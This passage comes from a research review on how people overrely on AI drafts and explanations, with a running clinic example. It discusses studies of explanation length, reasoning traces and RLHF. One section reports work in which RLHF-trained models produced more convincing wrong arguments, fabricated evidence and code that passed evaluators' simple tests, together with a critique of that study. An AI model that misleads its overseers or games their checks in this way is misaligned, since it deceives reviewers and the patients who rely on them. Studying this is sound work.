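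Answering before seeing the advice may help only some people in some cases. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two groups by how much they overrelied. People who overrelied in the first half of the session generally did so in the second. Under time pressure, the group that overrelied more solved 55% of hard puzzles correctly when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The other group did about equally well on these puzzles either way. A clinic could in principle ask for an independent answer only from some reviewers on difficult cases, but the researchers didn't test such a policy.

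For drafted letters, the extra time would probably be much longer than 14 seconds. Choosing a medicine from a list takes one click, while writing a reply to a patient is most of the work that the draft was supposed to save. A quicker method would be for the doctor to read the patient's message and note the main points of her answer before opening the draft. This might help her notice that a draft about a refill had left out the chest pain the patient also mentioned. It would be less likely to help her notice an outdated dose unless she also looked up the current one.

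Time pressure may also affect how people work after it ends. In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people do the same puzzles in four five-minute blocks, with timers in every other block. When the advice came first, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. People who started without timers worked faster in their second untimed block than in their first, after a timed block in between. Practice could explain some of this, but Swaroop and colleagues think people had learned to work quickly and kept doing so. If doctors do the same, comparing their busy mornings with their quiet ones would understate the effect of time pressure, because they would still rush somewhat on the quiet mornings.

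## Longer outputs

A doctor may send a long AI draft that contains a mistake because the length makes the draft look careful, or because it makes the mistake easier to miss. Experimenters can test for the first effect by lengthening an explanation while keeping the answer the same. Testing for the second requires outputs with planted errors and a record of which errors people catch.

### Length and confidence

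In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people judge answers from three LLMs. The questions were either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or trivia. Each participant saw an LLM's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and the trivia group was told not to look anything up, so participants had to judge the answers largely by how the explanations read.

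For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The shortest version gave only the answer and how sure the LLM was, with a median of nine words. Short explanations added a brief reason and had medians of 24 to 34 words, depending on the LLM. Long ones had medians of 64 to 115 words. An explanation of any length could express low, medium or high confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". Different participants saw different versions of the explanation for the same question, so hard questions did not put any one length at a disadvantage.

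People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. The answers were equally accurate whatever the length of the explanation.

The evidence is stronger for the effect of adding a reason than for the effect of lengthening it. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a difference than no difference, was over 100 for the step from nine words to a short explanation, and 25 for the step from short to long. The long explanations may also have contained more reasons, so length alone may not explain the second difference. Steyvers and colleagues cite a more direct test by Goldberg and colleagues, who found that people rated longer peer reviews of scientific papers as more persuasive and informative even when the information was the same.

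### Calibration and discrimination gaps

Steyvers and colleagues also compared people's confidence with the LLM's own, meaning the probability that the LLM assigned to its answer. Users do not normally see this number. To measure how far a set of probabilities is from the truth, the researchers sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

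Suppose a person gives 60 of 100 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 36 of those 60 (60%) are right. She gives the other 40 answers a 50% chance, and 20 of them are right. Her confidence is 30 points too high for the first group and matches her accuracy for the second, so her calibration error is 0.6 × 30, or 18 points. If the LLM's probabilities have a calibration error of 8 points, the calibration gap is 10 points. A simpler measure, average confidence minus accuracy, would let overconfidence in some answers cancel out underconfidence in others.

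With the LLMs' ordinary explanations, people had a much larger calibration error than the LLMs. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people were overconfident in the LLMs' answers. The choice of questions may have contributed, because the researchers deliberately included many that the LLMs were unsure about. The LLMs got only 50 to 63% of the selected questions right, so a person who expected them to perform as well as usual would have been overconfident. This does not affect the comparison between explanation lengths, because the same questions appeared at every length.

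The discrimination gap is the difference between how well LLMs and people can tell right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The LLMs' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, while people reading the ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. In the basic signal detection model, 0.59 corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.32, compared with 2.12 for the doctor in the earlier example.

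Longer explanations raised confidence without improving these sensitivity scores, which averaged 0.57 with the nine-word versions and 0.54 with the long explanations. The Bayes factor moderately favoured no difference. If a doctor sends every draft she considers at least 80% likely to be right, a general rise in her confidence will make her send more drafts, both correct and faulty. She will also have less reason to check them, because she will expect to find fewer mistakes.

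Steyvers and colleagues do not report how length affected people's own choices of answer, so the experiment does not show that long explanations led people to accept more wrong answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the LLM's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the LLM was right 39% of the time. People who knew little about the subject gained nothing by disagreeing. Misplaced confidence could do more harm in a clinic, where a doctor can find the error in the patient's record, but only if she thinks it worth looking.

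### Acceptance levels off

Maehigashi and Yamada (2025), in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, measured how often people accepted AI recommendations for choosing a route. In their first experiment, people accepted more recommendations with an explanation than without one, but an explanation of 300 Japanese characters had no significantly greater effect than one of 100.

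A second experiment added explanations of 50 and 1,000 characters. People accepted more recommendations when the explanations had 300 or 1,000 characters than when they had 50, and acceptance did not differ significantly between 100, 300 and 1,000. Maehigashi and Yamada conclude that there is a threshold at about 100 characters, which they equate to roughly 50 English words. The exact threshold is uncertain because the reported results do not show a clear difference in acceptance between 50 and 100 characters.

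The threshold is compatible with the results on confidence, because Steyvers and colleagues' short explanations were under 50 words and their long ones were over 50. Both studies therefore found an effect in about the same range. If acceptance levels off there, a 600-word letter may look no more trustworthy than a 150-word one. But the route experiments tested explanations attached to a recommendation, and people may judge a letter's thoroughness differently.

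In the second experiment, length affected acceptance but not ratings of trust, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the effect. The experiments didn't measure whether people were wrong to accept a recommendation, because choosing a route is partly a matter of taste, such as a preference for scenic roads. People could reasonably have accepted more recommendations because a fuller explanation told them something useful about the route.

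### Whether longer answers are more accurate

Several studies found that longer answers tend to be less accurate, which makes length a poor sign of accuracy. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) had two LLMs, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer short factual questions from three standard collections. Wrong answers tended to be longer. Given a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, a person who always guessed that the longer one was wrong would be correct about 64 to 73% of the time, depending on the LLM and the collection.

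People who read explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments achieved 59 to 60% on a similar measure, though the comparison is loose because the LLMs and the selection of questions differed. Still, on an unfamiliar subject, counting words may work about as well as reading an explanation, if the reader treats extra length as a warning. The 64 to 73% may be too high for ordinary errors, however, because the study counted refusals to answer as wrong, which would have strengthened the pattern if refusals were longer than answers.

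Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that longer responses to mathematics problems were also more often wrong, especially those above 10,000 tokens (the words and parts of words that an LLM processes). Responses that reached the maximum length were almost always wrong, but the pattern also held for responses that ended before that limit.

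Both of these results pool answers to different questions, so question difficulty could explain them. Suppose an LLM answers 100 easy questions in 100 words each and gets 95 right, then answers 100 hard ones in 300 words each and gets 60 right. Its 45 wrong answers average 278 words and its 155 right answers average 177. But within each group, length does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and cutting the hard answers to 100 words would not make them more accurate.

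Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, separated length from difficulty by having two small LLMs answer each mathematics question ten times. Harder questions produced longer responses, but accuracy also varied with length among responses to the same question. It peaked at one of the four shortest responses, depending on the model and the set of questions, and fell among the longest.

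Part of that fall may come from a limit of about 8,000 tokens on each response. On the harder set of questions, wrong responses averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so many probably reached the limit before the LLM had finished. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) avoided this by excluding responses with unfinished reasoning. The shortest response to a question was still more accurate than the longest, by up to 34.5 percentage points.

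Difficulty therefore explains only part of the pattern. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length matters mainly on questions that an LLM answers correctly in some attempts but not others. On those questions, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of a correct response, and much shorter or longer responses were less accurate. Length made little difference on questions that the LLM almost always or almost never answered correctly.

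The mathematics studies measured the length of an LLM's reasoning, the text it generates before its final answer. A doctor reviewing a letter sees the finished text, and a short letter may follow long reasoning. These results are therefore weak evidence about draft length.

### More words on the same topic

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had the LLM GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people at lengths of about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words. Because the people were the same at every length, topic difficulty could not explain differences in accuracy between lengths. An automated checker split each biography into single statements and compared them with Wikipedia, then compared any that Wikipedia did not support with Google search results.

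The share of supported statements fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For texts about 140 other subjects, such as a virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The declines are small, but a longer text also contains more statements. If a biography contains 12 statements per 100 words, the 100-word version averages 0.7 false statements and the 500-word version averages 5.7. Most of this increase comes from having five times as many statements, while the lower accuracy accounts for a factor of about 1.7.

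The decline in accuracy could be partly an artefact of the checker. It agreed with human judges on 89% of statements, so its error rate was larger than the decline it was measuring. This would not matter if its errors were equally common at every length, but longer biographies probably include more obscure facts, and the checker may have failed to find support for some that were true.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline and favour one they call facts exhaustion, in which an LLM uses its more reliable knowledge first and, when asked for more words, adds details it is less likely to get right. An early mistake did not generally cause later ones. When the researchers inserted an error into the first sentence, the statements after it remained about as accurate as before.

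Facts exhaustion may be less of a problem when an LLM drafts a letter from a patient's record, since the facts are in its input. It could still occur if the software requires a longer letter than the record can support.

A short draft isn't necessarily better overall, because an accurate draft can still omit something important. The reply about the refill was accurate and probably short, but it needed another sentence about the chest pain. Length may be a reasonable sign that a draft is complete, even if it is a poor sign that its statements are true.

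### Finding errors in short and long outputs

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people find errors in LLM outputs of different lengths. The 24 participants worked in fields such as finance, health care and technology. Each judged whether 15 outputs were correct. The outputs answered questions adapted from the Watson–Glaser test of critical thinking. A typical question asked whether a statement depends on a particular assumption. Each output gave a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion.

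The researchers planted an error in seven of the outputs by changing only the conclusion, so that it contradicted the analysis above it. They then divided the outputs into short, medium and long groups. The table gives the percentages their statistical model estimated, and d′ calculated from those percentages.

| Output length | Wrong outputs rejected (95% interval) | Wrongful acceptance | Right outputs rejected | d′ |
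|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 75% | 29% | −0.12 |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 46% | 19% | 0.99 |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 69% | 21% | 0.32 |

When outputs were short, people rejected correct ones about as often as wrong ones, so they showed no ability to tell them apart. They did best with medium outputs but still caught only about half of the errors. The difference between medium and long outputs was mostly in sensitivity, since people rejected correct outputs at nearly the same rate in both groups but caught far fewer wrong ones when the outputs were long.

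Friedman and colleagues had predicted that medium outputs would do best. They based this on a study of note-taking in which a moderate amount of AI help led to better test results than a large amount. A short output may give readers too little reasoning to compare with the conclusion, while a long one may make the contradiction harder to notice or make the answer look well supported. Friedman and colleagues did not record reading time or mental effort, so their results cannot show which of these explanations is right.

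It also provides little evidence that length caused the differences. Each question had only one output, so no question was tested at more than one length. The seven wrong outputs were divided among three length groups, an average of just over two per group, so one unusually easy question in the medium group could have produced much of its advantage. Friedman and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for differences between questions, but no model can reliably separate the effect of length from the effect of the questions when so few questions represent each length.

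The intervals are wide, and those for medium outputs overlap with those for short and long outputs. They may also be too narrow, because Friedman and colleagues don't describe adjusting for differences between participants. Each person made 15 judgments, and some people are probably better than others at finding errors. Friedman and colleagues also based the boundaries between short, medium and long on the lengths of the LLM's outputs, and other boundaries might have given a different result.

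Even the longest outputs in this experiment were fairly short. The outputs had between 42 and 150 words, and half had 70 or fewer. At Brysbaert's estimate of average reading speed, 238 words per minute, reading 150 words takes less than 40 seconds. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when a reviewer lacks the time or patience to finish reading.

The long explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' study were no closer to a realistic document. Maehigashi and Yamada's longest explanations were equivalent to about 500 English words, but their task had no planted errors. He and colleagues analysed code changes from real work, but the company's records do not identify which accepted changes were faulty, so they cannot show whether reviewers missed more in larger changes. None of these studies isolates how length affects people's acceptance of errors in documents or code changes of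 ordinary working size.

### Padding and evidence

The extra words in a longer output can be padding, new claims, or evidence for claims already made. All three take time to read, but they should affect wrongful acceptance differently.

| Text added to a draft | New chances for error | Help with verification |
|---|---|---|
| Padding, such as repeated reassurance | Few | None |
| Further claims, such as advice about diet | Many | Usually none |
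| Evidence, such as the current prescription | Few, if copied accurately | Some |

Suppose the doctor has two minutes to review a 300-word draft that gives an outdated dose, and reading it leaves her 45 seconds. If finding the current prescription takes a minute, she cannot check the dose. Another 40 words of reassurance would take ten seconds to read, leaving her even less time. If the software instead adds 40 words copied from the current prescription, the draft is just as long, but she can read the added words in ten seconds, compare the two doses in five, and finish with half a minute left.

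The benefit depends on where the evidence comes from. If the LLM generates the quotation, it may repeat the outdated dose, and the doctor will see two matching figures that are both wrong. If the software copies the text from the record, a match is stronger evidence that the dose is right. The form of the evidence matters too. In the maze experiments, people accepted wrong answers to hard mazes less often when the path was highlighted, but not when the same path was given as written directions.

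*Judging the Judges* (2026) used two comparisons to separate a preference for padding from a preference for completeness in LLMs that grade other LLMs' responses. In the first, the longer response was an expanded version of the shorter one but no better. In the second, the shorter response was incomplete. A judge that favours length alone will choose the longer response both times, while a judge that recognises quality will choose it only in the second comparison.

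Three of the four LLM judges tended to prefer the expanded response, while Claude leaned slightly towards the original. All four chose the complete response over the incomplete one at least 88% of the time, so a judge can prefer longer responses and still recognise missing material. Human reviewers may behave differently, which researchers could test with the same comparisons.

Further claims have a more complicated effect because they can add errors. Suppose the doctor has an 80% chance of catching each false statement, independently of the others. If a draft has one false statement, she misses it 20% of the time. If it has three, she misses at least one 49% of the time, but misses all three less than 1% of the time. If she corrects only what she notices, more errors will reach patients in longer drafts. If noticing one error makes her reject the draft or check it again from the beginning,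 she may stop a larger share of faulty long drafts than of faulty short ones.

### Where the error appears

A reviewer who runs out of time will miss errors near the end of a draft. In two minutes, the doctor can read only 80% of a 600-word draft. If she starts at the top and the error is equally likely to be anywhere, she has a 20% chance of never reaching it. A reviewer who skips to the conclusion will miss errors in the middle instead.

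The planted errors in Friedman and colleagues' experiment were all in the conclusion, where most readers would look. Some participants noticed that the conclusion contradicted reasoning that had seemed sound. Others deferred to the conclusion without examining the reasoning. An error in the middle of a letter, such as a wrong dose, may not contradict any other sentence in the draft, and the doctor can then discover it only by checking the record.

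Errors may also be more common later in a text. In Zhao and colleagues' biographies, about 97% of the statements in the first sentence were supported, compared with 91% of those after it. First sentences often give basic facts such as profession and date of birth, which an LLM is likely to get right. A reviewer who checked only the first sentence would find an error rate of about 3% and might expect the same in the rest of the text, where it was about 9%.

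## Explanations, reasoning traces and training on human approval

LLMs usually give reasons with their answers, and a plausible reason of any length can make a wrong answer more convincing. Suppose an LLM drafts a message telling a patient to take 10 mg of a drug, and the doctor reviewing it wonders where the figure came from. If the draft also mentions that a kidney test in March called for a lower dose, she may stop questioning the figure. The test result is real, but a colleague changed the dose again in June, so the draft is still wrong.

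The reason shows the doctor where to look, which saves her some searching if she opens the record. It also makes the draft seem well researched, so if she doesn't open the record, its only effect is to reassure her.

### Explanations and links to sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied both effects in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of them the participant gave the same wrong answer. The researchers then had participants try the questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or to say why it might be wrong. Participants kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases, and their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

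In the main experiment, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional LLM called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers had prepared the responses with real AI systems. Some contained only an answer, while others added an explanation of up to 180 words, three links to sources, or both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

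The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta, with the sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) that follow from those percentages.

| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
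| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

When Theta gave only an answer, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible. The comparisons between rows are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

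Without links, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. Taken alone, the 4.6-point increase could be due to chance, since its standard error is roughly three points. But with links, explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points, and chance is unlikely to explain both increases together. In signal detection terms, explanations mainly raised the criterion and changed sensitivity little.

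Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations without links received almost the same average rating for right answers (5.52) as for wrong ones (5.51). Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time when a wrong answer came without an explanation or links, but only 28% of the time when it came with an explanation.

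Links on their own had a better effect, raising acceptance of right answers by about six points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by ten. This fits the cost-benefit account, because a link makes checking easier. However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to open links, so some of this gap may reflect greater care among those who did.

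The links in this experiment led to real pages that were mostly accurate, but LLMs sometimes cite sources that do not exist or do not support their claims. Several participants wrote that links alone made an answer more credible, so false links could mislead the many people who never open them.

Adding an explanation to the links undid most of their benefit, raising acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. People opened links slightly less often when they also had an explanation, although this could be due to chance. A clinic that wants doctors to check a dose might therefore do better to show them the current prescription without explaining why the dose is right.

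### Contradictions within an explanation

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make the share about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

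The contradictions arose by accident when the researchers generated the responses, and they occurred in only three questions. Those questions may have been easier for other reasons. But several participants pointed out the conflict in the Brazil answer, so at least some people used it to find the error.

Even so, participants accepted about seven in ten answers that the accompanying text contradicted. The texts were short, and participants only had to compare two numbers to find the Brazil error. Friedman and colleagues' participants also missed many conclusions that contradicted the analysis above them. Making an LLM's text more consistent without making its answers more accurate would remove even the warning that these contradictions provide.

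### Reviewers who cannot check the answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who had little to rely on besides the explanation. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems.

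Each person judged whether an LLM's answers to eight problems were correct. Four were right and four were wrong, and each correct judgment earned 25 cents. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

- One group saw only the answer.
- Another also saw the reasoning trace, the text that the LLM DeepSeek R1 had generated before reaching its answer.
- A third saw a summary of the trace in fewer than 250 words, similar to what many commercial AI systems display.
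- A fourth saw an explanation that another LLM had generated afterwards to argue that the answer was correct.
- The last group saw arguments for and against the answer, each up to 250 words long.

Palod and colleagues focus on a measure they call false trust:

false trust = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all outputs accepted

The false trust rate depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong, and it differs from the wrongful acceptance rate. Participants who saw only the answer had a false trust rate of 47.3%. If they had behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong one time in ten, the rate would have been about 9%. The table gives both measures and the d′ calculated from the acceptance rates.

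| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrongful acceptance | False trust | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues' figures for reasoning traces do not support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw a trace accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was about 60%, the same as that of people who saw arguments for and against, and their d′, which measures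 the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was slightly higher. The trace group differed from the for-and-against group mainly in criterion, or readiness to accept an answer, and accepted more right and wrong answers.

The paper also says that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues attribute this to participants knowing too little to judge an answer on its own. That may be right, but it would also mean that the explanations gave participants some useful information.

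Participants' ratings suggest that a trace may have helped by serving as a warning when it was confusing. Participants found 56.5% of traces helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and accepted 86.7% of the answers that came with those traces. When they did not find the trace helpful, they accepted only 35.6% of answers and judged 66.7% correctly, compared with 55.8% when they found it helpful. By contrast, participants found 83% of one-sided explanations helpful, the highest share for any format, and the group shown them also had the highest wrongful acceptance rate. A clinic that chose the format its doctors found most helpful might therefore choose the one that led to the most errors.

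The differences in wrongful acceptance are uncertain because each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. The 95% interval is 44% to 64% for the answer alone and 37% to 57% for arguments for and against. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were significantly higher with a one-sided explanation than with arguments for and against, by a factor of 1.73. The raw difference between these two formats is 11 points, with a margin of error of about 14, so its statistical significance depends on the model's adjustments. None of the other three formats differed significantly from arguments for and against in the model.

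Arguments against an answer might also make people suspicious of right answers. In Palod and colleagues' printed example, the LLM solves a calculus problem correctly, and the case against its answer lists possible mistakes that the solution does not contain. Compared with the one-sided explanation, the two-sided version lowered acceptance of right answers by about six points and of wrong answers by about 11, so much of its advantage came from making people more cautious. It could also be twice as long, and reading it would take time from a doctor with a full queue.

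A doctor can open the patient's record, but these participants could not look anything up. They were more like a doctor who has no time to open the record and has to judge a draft by how it reads.

### Training on approval

People's tendency to accept persuasive errors may also affect how LLMs develop. Developers train many LLMs with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people to rate outputs or choose the better of two. Asking people to judge every output would cost too much, so developers use these judgments to train a second AI system, the reward model, to predict which outputs people will prefer. They then adjust the LLM so that the reward model scores its outputs higher.

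This method rewards correct answers only as far as people can recognise them. When people approve or reject single answers, the approval rate is:

approval rate = share right × approval of right answers + share wrong × wrongful acceptance rate

Suppose an LLM answers half of its questions correctly, and people approve 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The overall approval rate is then 60%. If training raises the share of right answers to 75%, approval rises to 70%. If training leaves accuracy at 50% but makes wrong answers so convincing that people approve 60% of them, approval also rises to 70%. A developer who looks only at approval cannot tell these outcomes apart.

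Training on human approval can make an LLM more persuasive without making it more accurate, even if nobody intends this. If people tend to approve answers with confident, detailed arguments, the reward model will learn to score such arguments highly, and the LLM will learn to generate more of them, including for wrong answers. Kim and colleagues think people's preference for detailed responses is probably why LLMs explain their answers by default. The risk should be greatest when accuracy is hard to improve, because persuasion is then the easier way to raise the score.

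### A disputed test with three-minute reviews

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small LLM from Meta, to answer questions about long passages by choosing one of two possible answers and arguing for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had established the right answers, so a reader with enough time could generally have found the LLM's errors.

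The researchers applied RLHF with two reward models. One was specific to the task and imitated people's judgments of similar arguments. The other was general and came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two chatbots. The researchers also trained a programming model, Deepseek-Coder 7B, without a reward model. They rewarded it for programs that passed two simple tests, because their evaluators usually checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

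They then recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge the answers to questions about passages. The evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes for each question. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests on it. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the LLM before or after RLHF.

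| Task | Wrongful acceptance before RLHF | Wrongful acceptance after RLHF | All judgments wrong before RLHF | All judgments wrong after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

RLHF barely improved the accuracy of the LLMs' answers, but it raised evaluators' approval of them by 6 to 14 percentage points. Reduced effort does not easily explain this, because evaluators used the full three minutes on passages both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs after it. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

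Wen and colleagues compared the LLM's outputs from before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, its arguments were sometimes inconsistent. One started by supporting answer A and ended by supporting B, which made the error easy to find. After RLHF, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The LLM fabricated evidence both before and after, but evaluators found the later fabrications more convincing, especially when they contained statistics. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one case, a faulty program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set.

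The evaluators also had far more text than they could read. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. A common rule of thumb for English is three words for every four tokens, and Brysbaert's average reading speed is 238 words per minute, which gives:

words in a passage ≈ 5,000 × 0.75 = 3,750

words read in three minutes ≈ 3 × 238 = 714

share of the passage read ≈ 714 ÷ 3,750 = 19%

Reading a whole passage would take almost 16 minutes, and the evaluators also had to read the question and the LLM's argument. Reading a 100-word argument took 25 seconds and lowered the share to about 16%. An evaluator might still find the decisive sentence by skimming or looking for a name from the question, but she could rarely know that nothing elsewhere in the passage contradicted the argument.

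### Missing text during training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute what the experiment shows about RLHF. While trying to build on it, they noticed that the LLMs they trained with its code chose the same option, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. They then examined the code and found several problems that they regard as serious bugs.

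The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the LLM's argument, not the passage, so they could score how plausible an argument sounded but had no direct way to check it. The LLM received a passage during training, but the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used another LLM, GPT-4o, to compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it classified 86 to 88% of the shortened versions as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

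An LLM in this position usually cannot learn to answer correctly, and the reward model would not reliably reward it for doing so, so it can only learn to argue better. Training on approval is most likely to produce persuasive errors under these conditions, which a developer would normally try to avoid.

The programming task had a milder form of the same problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the LLM's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to read.

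They then repeated one of the three training experiments, the one with passages and the general reward model. They gave full passages to both the LLM and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the LLM give its reasoning before its answer. The reward model's scores rose during training, as in the original experiment, but accuracy rose too, from 49% to 72%. In the original, it had stayed at about 50%.

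Chandna and colleagues had made several changes at once, so they ran another version that kept the newer LLM but went back to the shortened passages and withheld the passage from the reward model. Accuracy ended only slightly above chance, which shows how much the full passages had helped. But the LLM did not show reward hacking, which means learning to score well without doing what its developers want. The researchers define this as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and that did not happen.

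They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, yet it did not return when they removed the text again. The older LLM or the different prompt must have contributed, perhaps in combination with the missing text. Their definition is also narrow. If an LLM's scores rise while its accuracy stays near chance, it may still have become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, which was Wen and colleagues' concern.

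Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so they do not know how often people would accept wrong answers from their corrected LLM. They also did not rerun the experiments with the task-specific reward model or the programs. Each training run needed eight powerful processors for about three days, and their budget was limited.

In correspondence with the critics, Wen and colleagues said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real evaluators do not have time to check a long article, and judges in earlier research had not seen the whole text either. They also argued that popular training software often shortens long texts, and that companies with less computing power than the largest AI developers may have to do the same. They still describe the misleading behaviour as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts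 as unintended.

This reply's point about the reward model is partly convincing, since people who rate outputs in a hurry do leave much of the source unread. But the judges in the earlier research had other help, such as marks showing which quotations came from the text. The reply also does not explain why the LLM should have to answer questions about a passage without receiving most of it. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs, which do not include the passage, but the paper does not discuss this omission or mention that the passages were shortened. A reader would reasonably have assumed that the set-up was ordinary RLHF.

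### The evaluators' mistakes

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes LLMs better at misleading people, but does not refute it in general. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from their own users. But they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on paid raters' judgments.

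The evaluators read real outputs with the full passage available, so the bugs in the training do not change what they accepted. They accepted 41 to 47% of the wrong answers about passages before RLHF and 65 to 70% afterwards. The researchers had already dropped ten of their original 45 evaluators for low accuracy, particularly those who agreed blindly with the LLM, so these rates might have been higher with less careful people.

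The before-and-after comparison also isolates the effect of the argument unusually well. Wen and colleagues calculated wrongful acceptance only from questions that the LLM got wrong both before and after RLHF. Each question had two possible answers, so the LLM must have chosen the same wrong one both times. The question, passage, answer and time limit were the same, and only the argument differed. Whatever caused the LLM to change its argument, the change raised wrongful acceptance by about 24 percentage points.

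The experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to hurry, because every evaluator had the same three minutes. It also had no group that answered the questions without an LLM. The researchers had paired each right answer with the most tempting wrong one, so some readers would have chosen the wrong answer on their own. A person guessing at random between two options would accept half of the wrong answers, so even the lower rates were not much better than chance.

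An LLM shown very little of the passage has to invent its evidence, while a current system with the full text is more likely to misread or overlook something, so their arguments may differ. But clinic software can also give an LLM an incomplete record. If the record leaves out the June prescription, the LLM may draft a consistent, well-argued letter with the March dose, and the doctor will find nothing wrong with it unless she looks up the prescription herself.

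## Professionals reviewing outputs with planted errors

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether their edits had removed the errors.

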